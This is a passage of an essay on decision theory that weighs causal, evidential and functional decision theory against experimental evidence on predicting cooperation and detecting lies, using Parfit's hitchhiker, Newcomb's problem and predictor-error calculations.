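The players' forecasts were right about 76% of the time. Chance would have given about 65%, since most people cooperated and most forecasts were of cooperation. But someone who always guessed "cooperate", without any conversation, would have been right 74% of the time. The conversation hardly improved the players' overall accuracy, though it did help them pick out some of the people who were more likely to cheat.

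Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and pooled them with Frank's and two others, by Brosig and Reed. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge expects cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that she expects it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means she can't tell them apart. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

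Suppose that 70% of people cooperate and that a judge trusts 60% of the defectors she meets. With a ratio of 2.19, she trusts about 77% of the cooperators. Of the people she trusts, 75% cooperate, and of the people she distrusts, 42% defect. She is right about 66% of the time, so she too would do better by trusting everyone and being right 70% of the time.

People still do better at this than at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's averages correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.4, although the tasks differ so much that the comparison is rough. Talking to someone for 10 to 30 minutes, with money at stake and a chance to ask questions, may well be more informative than listening to a short statement.

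The six studies didn't agree closely. The ratio was 0.90 in the first of Sparks and colleagues' own studies, so the forecasts were no better than chance, but it was 4.00 in their third. The first study had the largest groups, with up to four people, so each person may have had less chance to study the others. In the third, players knew that the others would learn what they had chosen, which made defecting riskier. Sparks and colleagues also left out anyone who openly promised to defect. Partners had always forecast these players' choices correctly, so including them would have raised the measured accuracy.

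Theory also gives reasons not to expect judges to do much better than this. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* discusses an evolutionary arms race between the ability to read other people and the ability to manipulate them, which could end in a standoff or with one ahead. Frank argued that natural selection favours closer scrutiny where cheats do more damage. By the same reasoning, it should favour better deception where successful cheating brings larger gains, and in a prisoner's dilemma a player always gains more by cheating a cooperator than by cooperating with her.

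### What the judges may have been reading

A correct forecast doesn't show what the judge based it on. She may have noticed a decision the other person had already made, or a lasting trait such as warmth. She may have relied on something the person said, or on knowing that most people cooperate. Researchers allow for that general tendency to cooperate by comparing accuracy with chance, but the other explanations are hard to separate.

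In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) told 105 students, in groups of three, only that they would be having a conversation. After ten minutes, each student got $3 for each partner and could keep it or pass it to that partner, in which case the experimenters doubled it. The students didn't know about this game while they were talking, so they couldn't have shown any intentions about it.

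The students cooperated in 66% of cases. When they guessed whether their partners had cooperated, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have given 136 correct answers. Other people guessed after watching videos of the conversations. Viewers who learned about the game only after watching were right in 228 of 409 cases, compared with about 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance.

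The students apparently expected their partners to act as they themselves had. In 87% of cases, their guess about a partner matched what they had just done to that partner. They had chosen before they guessed, so some who defected may have guessed that their partners would too in order to feel better about their own choice. Manson and colleagues also coded four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of them predicted who would defect.

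The difference between announced and unannounced games suggests that people can detect an intention, or hear it in a promise, more easily than character. If character were easy to see, ten minutes of small talk should have revealed some of it. More than 90% of the students made the same choice towards both partners, so they had some consistent tendency that a good judge might have found. But the studies also differ in other ways, such as how long people talked and whether they chose or guessed first. Manson and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments with unannounced games in which people made accurate forecasts, though in one only the more trusting participants did.

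In Reed's experiment, people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than people who showed contempt. The driver would be looking for this sort of sign. It appears while the person is talking about the choice she will make, and people don't need to be experts at spotting fleeting movements to see it.

*Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher 2005) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on any visible mark of honesty. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other person to. Two people who have talked and exchanged promises often know whether they have convinced each other, and each can use that to predict the other's choice. Predictions in the study were better than chance, so the players were what Gauthier calls translucent, but not translucent enough to keep selfish players from earning more than conditional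 cooperators.

Conditional cooperation may also matter when the stakes are high. *Interlude for Behavioral Economics* describes a television game show in which two players split a pot of money equally if both chose "Friend" and got nothing if both chose to cheat. Players chose "Friend" about 45% of the time, however large the pot, and seemed to want to do so only if they expected the other player to do the same. As the series went on, contestants who had seen earlier episodes began to base their choices on what they could observe about their opponents.

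A conditional cooperator should be easier to predict in the desert than in these games. The traveller decides whether to pay after the driver has done his part, so she doesn't need to guess whether he will, and he only needs to know whether she returns favours. Experiments with simultaneous choices can't measure how well people judge this, because a player who defects may be selfish or may only have expected the other player to defect.

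FDT gives the traveller a reason to pay only if the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's reasoning. None of these experiments tested whether a judge's forecast would have changed if the person had decided differently. The announced games give some support for such a connection, since players knew about the choice while they talked, but the connection they show is modest.

### A lie and a mistake

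Ekman's claims all concern people who are hiding something, such as a traveller who says she will pay while planning not to. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay, but later doesn't, has nothing to hide, so no false smile or flash of fear will reveal that she won't pay.

Studies of lie detection avoid this complication by using people who know that their statements are false. The experiments on cooperation don't separate people who lied from people who changed their minds, because they record what people did and not what they intended while they were talking. Some defectors had probably lied to their partners. Others may have meant to cooperate until they were alone with the decision, so a partner who expected them to cooperate may have read their intentions correctly.

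Even a perfect reader of faces would miss travellers who sincerely promise to pay but later change their minds. Suppose that 100 travellers promise to pay, of whom 10 are lying and 20 are sincere but will change their minds in town. A driver who catches every liar takes the other 90, but 20 of them (22%) still don't pay. Since people tend to overestimate their own generosity, sincere mistakes could easily cost the driver more than lies do.

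The line between the two cases isn't completely sharp. A traveller may flinch when she hears the price, or hesitate before saying yes, without having thought "I won't pay". She has still registered some reluctance, and the driver may see it. He may then have a better idea of what she will do than she has. But her face can't show a temptation she hasn't yet registered at all.

The driver can do something about this by asking the traveller to imagine standing at the cash machine with nobody to make her pay. She then has to consider the choice now, and any doubts may show. In the laboratory, the choice usually followed soon after the conversation, in the same building and in much the same mood. But the traveller has to imagine a choice she will make hours later, when she is safe and no longer thirsty, and she may be wrong about how much the $1,000 will matter to her then.

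## How a predictor's errors change the choice

A driver can misread a traveller's face, and the traveller can be wrong about whether she will pay, so the driver's forecast may be only slightly better than a guess. Whether she still has a reason to pay depends on how much she stands to gain and why his forecasts tend to be right. Newcomb's problem is a simpler place to start because its predictor doesn't have to rely on the chooser's opinion of herself.

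Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* about people who take one box, and equally often about people who take both. Someone who takes only the opaque box can expect *p* × $1,000,000. Someone who takes both gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor wrongly expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. Taking one box is worth more when

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-p)\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

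which is true when *p* is more than 0.5005. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, one box is worth $510,000 on average and both are worth $491,000.

MacAskill says in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem, and with these prizes that is almost exactly true. The required accuracy is this low because the million is a thousand times the sure prize. With the $3 and $1 that Naito and Shirado offered, the predictor would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

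A follower of EDT would reason this way, while a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever *p* is. A follower of LDT needs to know how far the forecast depends on her decision procedure, and *p* doesn't measure this.

### Accuracy without dependence

Imagine a predictor who manages to reproduce a person's decision procedure with probability *q*. The rest of the time he falls back on a guess that has nothing to do with how she decides, such as the toss of a coin. If he reproduces her procedure, she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. If he guesses, the box is equally likely to be full whatever she does, so she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Her average gain from taking one box is therefore

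$$q \times 999{,}000 - (1-q)\times 1{,}000 = q \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000$$

and she should take one box when *q* is more than 0.001. If the fallback guess is a coin toss, a predictor with *q* = 0.001 is right 50.05% of the time, so this is the earlier threshold in another form. Critch's predictor, who is perfect 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, is right only 55% of the time but makes taking one box worth $99,000 more.

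The two thresholds differ when a predictor's guesses are right for some other reason. Suppose 90% of people take one box and the predictor always guesses "one box". He is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual people. Since he fills the box for everybody, taking both always pays $1,000 more, so a follower of LDT takes both, as does a follower of EDT who knows how he works. He is right about everyone who takes one box and wrong about everyone who takes both, whereas the calculation with *p* assumed that he was equally accurate about both groups.

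EDT and LDT can disagree about a predictor who bases his predictions on a trait, such as nationality in MacAskill's example. Suppose 90% of people with Scottish ancestry take one box, 90% of people with English ancestry take both, and the two groups are equal in size. The predictor fills the box only for those with Scottish ancestry, so he is right 90% of the time about each choice. A woman who knows her family is Scottish can be sure the box is full, so she takes both boxes under either theory.

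A woman who grew up in an orphanage and doesn't know where her family came from is in a different position, because her choice would be evidence about her ancestry. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $900,000 to her and taking both is worth $101,000, so she should take one, unless she can already feel an inclination that reveals her ancestry. Under LDT, she should take both, since her ancestry would be the same whatever her decision procedure recommended.

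Yudkowsky and Soares model a predictor's mistakes differently. Their predictor reads the agent's procedure every time but has a 1% chance of forecasting the opposite of what it recommends, so even a wrong forecast depends on the procedure. The agent's expected payoff is $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, a difference of $979,000. The difference would be the same with a predictor who reproduces her procedure 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin.

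An agent who follows FDT in this model can be 99% sure, before she chooses, that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still wouldn't take both boxes, because to work out what taking both is worth, she imagines her procedure recommending it, and in that case the box is probably empty.

A chooser is more likely to know a predictor's record than how he works. Suppose he has been right 60% of the time about each choice. The box was then full for 60% of the people who took it alone and for 40% of those who took both. If this 20-point gap came entirely from his modelling how people decide, *q* would be 0.2. Suppose the chooser gives that only a 1% chance and otherwise expects him to rely on some trait. Her average estimate of *q* is then 0.002, which is twice the threshold, so under LDT she takes one box. If the prizes were $3 and $1, she should take both boxes even if she were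 certain that he had modelled her, because 0.2 × $3 is $0.60, less than the $1 she would give up by taking one.

An experimenter could learn more by teaching a random half of the participants an argument for taking both boxes before the predictor studies them. If his forecasts changed along with their choices, he would be responding to something about how they decide. A predictor who goes by ancestry would make the same forecasts whether or not they had been taught the argument.

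### Two links to the driver

In the hitchhiker's case, if the driver learns what the traveller will do only from her self-forecast, her choice affects her chance of a ride through two links. Her self-forecast has to reflect what she would do in town, and the driver's decision has to reflect her self-forecast. Four probabilities describe these links:

- *a* is the chance that someone who would pay in town expects to pay.
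- *b* is the chance that someone who would refuse in town expects to pay.
- *c* is the chance that the driver takes someone who expects to pay.
- *d* is the chance that the driver takes someone who expects to refuse.

A payer gets a ride with probability *ac* + (1 − *a*)*d*, and a refuser gets one with probability *bc* + (1 − *b*)*d*. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the difference that being a payer makes:

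$$(a-b)(c-d)$$

If either bracket is zero, the traveller's choice has no effect on whether she gets a ride. This happens if her expectations are unrelated to what she will do, however well the driver reads faces, or if he can't read her face, however well she knows herself. Because the brackets are multiplied, her choice makes only a small difference to her chance of a ride when she is moderately good at predicting herself and he is moderately good at reading her.

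To illustrate, let *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.45. These figures are invented, not measured. Payers then get a ride 57% of the time and refusers 51%, a difference of 0.4 × 0.15 = 6 points. If rescue is worth *R* dollars to the traveller and the fare is $1,000, paying is the better policy when

$$0.57\,(R-1{,}000) > 0.51\,R$$

which means that *R* must be more than $9,500. A traveller who values her life at $1,000,000 is far above that. For her, a policy of paying is worth $569,430 on average and a policy of refusing is worth $510,000, so she would have reason to pay any fare up to about $105,000. If rescue were worth only $5,000, because someone else would probably come along by evening, refusers would do better, with $2,550 on average against $2,280.

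The next table shows how the threshold changes when one of the links improves or fails.

| Case | Payers who get a ride | Refusers who get a ride | Paying is better if rescue is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | 57% | 51% | $9,500 |
| Traveller always forecasts correctly | 60% | 45% | $4,000 |
| Driver always reads her forecast correctly | 80% | 40% | $2,000 |
| Neither makes mistakes | 100% | 0% | $1,000 |
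| Refusers expect to pay as often as payers do | 57% | 57% | No amount |

If the driver judged honesty as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, who believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, the threshold in the illustrative case would rise to about $18,600. So even if the driver is poor at judging honesty and the traveller is not very good at predicting her own behaviour, she can have a reason to pay if her life is at stake, but not if she would only be late for dinner.

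The calculation treats the whole gap between *a* and *b* as dependence, which may overstate it. A cheerful temperament might make people more likely both to repay a driver and to expect that they will. That part of the gap would remain even if a particular cheerful woman's decision procedure led her to refuse. The driver might also favour kind faces, which may be more common among payers. Someone who used EDT to choose a policy in the desert would count these correlations, but a follower of LDT would leave them out, so her threshold would be higher than one calculated from how often payers and refusers actually get rides.

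### Already in town

A traveller who has reached the cash machine can calculate the same threshold by looking back. Suppose that out of 100 requests for a ride, a payer would get 57 rides and a refuser would get 51. Assume also that any driver who would take a refuser would take a payer, so those 51 rides are among the 57. The chance that she would have been rescued even as a refuser is then 51/57, or about 89%, and the chance that the ride depended on her being a payer is 6/57, or about 11%. By LDT's standard, she should pay if 6/57 of the value of rescue is more than $1,000, which means that rescue must be worth more than $9,500.

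The assumption about drivers matters. If some of them would have taken her only as a refuser, more of her 57 rides depended on her being a payer, but she also missed some rides because she was a payer. She can't see those missed rides from town. In the extreme case, whether a driver would take her as a payer is unrelated to whether he would take her as a refuser. She would then put her chance of rescue as a refuser at only 51%, so paying would seem worthwhile to her if rescue is worth more than about $2,040. As a policy, paying would still be worthwhile only if rescue is worth more than $9,500.

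These figures make no difference to followers of CDT and EDT once they are in town, because they treat the ride as already settled. Both would refuse to pay whether the driver was right 51% or 99% of the time.

In the desert, however, a woman who would otherwise refuse to pay the fare could benefit from a contract that forced her to pay. With the illustrative figures, the certainty that she would pay would raise her chance of a ride from 51% to 60%. If her life is worth $1,000,000, she could gain up to $89,400 from the contract.

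Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that how someone came to face a choice is irrelevant to what they should do. In his example, a man can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, so he may threaten even someone who would refuse. Once threatened, that person loses far more by refusing than by paying.

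A commenter answered that people who follow FDT still do better, because they rarely receive such threats. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought it fairer to test how well a theory does across many decision problems, however those problems came about. The blackmailer's mistakes matter to the argument because, if he never made any, nobody who would refuse could be in the position Schwarz describes. They don't settle which test is right, though.

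In other problems, CDT's advice can depend on how accurate the predictor is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a traveller who learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death has already forecast which city she will be in and will wait there. She values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus for free or flee to Aleppo for $1. If Death's forecasts are perfect and she follows CDT, she has reason to flee once she is confident that she will stay, and reason to stay once she is confident that she will flee. On Joyce's account, her deliberation ends when she thinks there is a 50.05% chance that she will stay.

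A follower of CDT escapes this difficulty if Death is right no more than 50.05% of the time, because she can then be sure that she will stay and have no reason to change her mind. A follower of FDT stays and saves the dollar in either case, because she expects Death's forecast to match whichever choice she considers. In this problem, CDT, unlike FDT, makes a person's choice depend on what she predicts she will do.

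### Small changes and sudden switches

MacAskill objects that, under FDT, a tiny change in how a predictor works can reverse what a person should do. He imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in it. A follower of FDT takes both boxes in this case. He then supposes that someone examines the process and puts the money in if the process will make the person take one box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to want her to take one box now, though the only difference is that the influence passes through another agent. One could also make the process more complicated, step by step, until it amounted to a full predictor. FDT's advice would switch at some step, and he finds it very implausible that so small a physical change could matter.

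The extra agent in his example shouldn't change FDT's advice. She looks only at the process, which would be the same whatever the chooser's procedure recommended, so a follower of FDT should take both boxes with or without her. If the process did depend on what the procedure recommended, the follower should take one box, whether or not she was there. Yudkowsky and Soares contributed to this confusion by contrasting a predictor who reasons about the agent with a lesion that doesn't.

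The gradual series is harder to answer. One reply is that any theory that selects the best option must switch somewhere, because a small improvement can make a slightly worse act the better choice. Nobody thinks this counts against expected utility. With the predictor who sometimes reproduces a person's procedure, the switch comes at *q* = 0.001. Taking both boxes is better by $100 when *q* is 0.0009, and taking one is better by the same amount when *q* is 0.0011, so a person close to the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

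This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. FDT's formula uses a graph that shows whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure. If a tiny physical change could add that connection, the gain from taking one box might jump from −$1,000 to $979,000. Uncertainty about whether the connection exists could make the jump less abrupt, as it did for the chooser who thought there was a 1% chance of modelling. But MacAskill was asking about the facts she is unsure of, not her uncertainty about them. FDT still lacks the account of similar procedures needed to answer him.

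### When others notice a change of plan

Game theorists can analyse many of the same situations without subjunctive dependence. They usually treat players as opaque, so that if one player changes her plan, the others still follow theirs. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other, and each must discuss the decision with its board, so the decision may leak. Suppose suing brings a firm $10,000 and being sued costs it $200,000. If a firm's managers believe the other firm would sue in return on hearing of their plan, they should not sue if the chance of a leak is above 5%.

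The choice depends on the managers' beliefs about how the other firm would react, and Halpern and Pass allow almost any such beliefs. They ask which strategies are still possible if all players are rational, believe that the others would remain rational even if they themselves changed strategy, believe that the others believe the same, and so on. A player can then rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than another strategy's worst. Leaving the other firm alone can't be ruled out, because at best it costs nothing, whereas suing may leave both firms $190,000 worse off. If the managers assumed that the other firm's choice would stay the same whatever they did, they would have to sue.

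Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. A player intends to cooperate, which means paying a cost to give her partner a larger benefit. She thinks there is a chance α that her partner would notice if she switched to defecting, in which case he would defect too. If he notices nothing, she thinks he will cooperate with probability β. By cooperating she can expect β × benefit − cost, and by defecting she can expect (1 − α) × β × benefit. So she should cooperate if and only if

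$$\alpha \times \beta \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost}$$

If the benefit is ten times the cost and she thinks 60% of people cooperate, she should cooperate as long as her chance of giving herself away is more than about 17%.

The same reasoning works for a traveller in the desert who plans to pay and considers changing her mind. With the illustrative figures, she would lose 6 of every 57 rides she would otherwise have got. Each of those rides saves her life, and giving up the plan saves her $1,000 whenever she still gets to town, so she should stick to it if rescue is worth more than $9,500. LDT gives the same threshold, but the reasoning here is causal, because changing her plan would change her face, which would change what the driver does.

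The two approaches disagree once the traveller is in town. Capraro and Halpern hold that a player who already knows what the other has done is no longer translucent and so defects. They use this to explain an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which about 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63% when they didn't. By the same reasoning, the traveller should keep her money, because the driver can no longer react to anything she does.

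A traveller who foresees this will have trouble planning to pay at all, as Parfit's traveller did. The model avoids the problem by starting with a player who already intends to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern defend this starting point with experiments in which people were more cooperative when they had to decide quickly. The model therefore explains why a woman who means to pay wouldn't drop the plan in front of the driver, but not why she would pay afterwards.

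It also explains behaviour by people's beliefs about being noticed, which may be wrong. In many of the experiments, the players were strangers who communicated only through computers and couldn't see each other. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life into the laboratory. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. A traveller who makes this mistake will think the driver reads her better than he does, and she may pay when his actual accuracy doesn't justify it.

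Capraro and Halpern call for experiments to measure how translucent people think they are. They also acknowledge that a model in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off predicts the same patterns in the games they studied. So those patterns can't show whether people cooperate because they expect others to notice or because they care about the result, as the conscience view holds.

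### The predictor as another player

Pragmatic FDT, the modified theory from 2026, does without a general account of when two decision procedures are the same. Instead, an agent first calculates the expected value of the act CDT recommends. Then, for each possible match between her choices and some other process, she calculates the highest expected value she could get by relying on it, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real and the process won't depend on her choice. She departs from CDT only if the best of these values is higher than that of CDT's act.

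In Newcomb's problem, an agent who first assumes that the opaque box is empty will take one box if the chance of a real match is more than 0.001, as before. If she first thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, the chance has to be more than 0.002, because her estimate of what both boxes are worth already includes half a million dollars.

This comparison causes trouble for an agent who knows herself well. If she is sure that she will take one box and that the predictor has foreseen it, she is also sure that the box is full. By CDT's standard, taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000. That is more than the $1,000,000 she can get by relying on the match between prediction and choice, so she goes back to taking both. To avoid this, she would have to assume that the prediction also matches her choice when she values taking both boxes, as Yudkowsky and Soares's agent does.

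Pragmatic FDT accepts MacAskill's claim that the advice switches as predictors become more sophisticated, and adds that it can switch more than once. An agent normally takes one box when the predictor simulates her, but if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in real life. On this view, the advice changes when the agent gains or loses a match she can use, which need not be when the predictor's accuracy changes.

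The theory also distinguishes predictors who forecast what will happen from those who forecast what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. The hitchhiker's driver forecasts whether the traveller would pay him once in town, and if he thinks she would refuse, she never gets there. Pragmatic FDT treats such a predictor as another player in a game. Someone proposing how to split a sum of money makes a similar forecast when she offers a fair share because she thinks the other person would reject an unfair one, leaving both with nothing.

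*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which a person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the person to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person sees a bomb in the left-hand box and a note explaining that the predictor expected them to take the right-hand one. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill, the paper's author, thinks that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

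Pragmatic FDT compares the predictor to criminals who encrypt a company's data for ransom only if they expect the company to pay. A company that never pays will rarely suffer an attack, but it loses its data when the criminals misjudge it. Likewise, the policy in the bomb case usually saves $100 but in rare cases kills you. The comparison makes the advice easier to understand, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection to following the policy in the one case where it kills you.

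The advice also requires a predictor with a far lower error rate than people achieve. If someone values her life at $1,000,000, a policy of going left even when she sees a bomb is worthwhile only if the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. With a human predictor, a follower of FDT would pay the $100. The choice also depends on what the predictor simulated, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out. If the simulated person saw no bomb, a real person who sees one can infer that the predictor erred, and even under LDT she should go right.

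The hitchhiker's calculation also changes if the driver is treated as a player, because it took the driver's chances of giving a ride as fixed. Suppose that the driver cares only about money, that the trip costs him $500, and that he can always tell what a traveller expects to do. As before, 80% of payers and 40% of refusers expect to pay. If fewer than a third of travellers are payers, even someone who expects to pay will probably refuse, so the driver takes nobody. If more than three quarters are payers, even someone who expects to refuse will probably pay, so he takes everybody. Between those limits, he takes only the travellers who expect to pay.

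A selfish follower of LDT therefore has a reason to pay this driver only if a moderate share of travellers pay. When nearly everyone pays, she would have got the ride anyway and can keep her money. But she also has to consider how many other travellers reason the same way, because if enough do, they will all stop paying together and the driver will start to turn people away.
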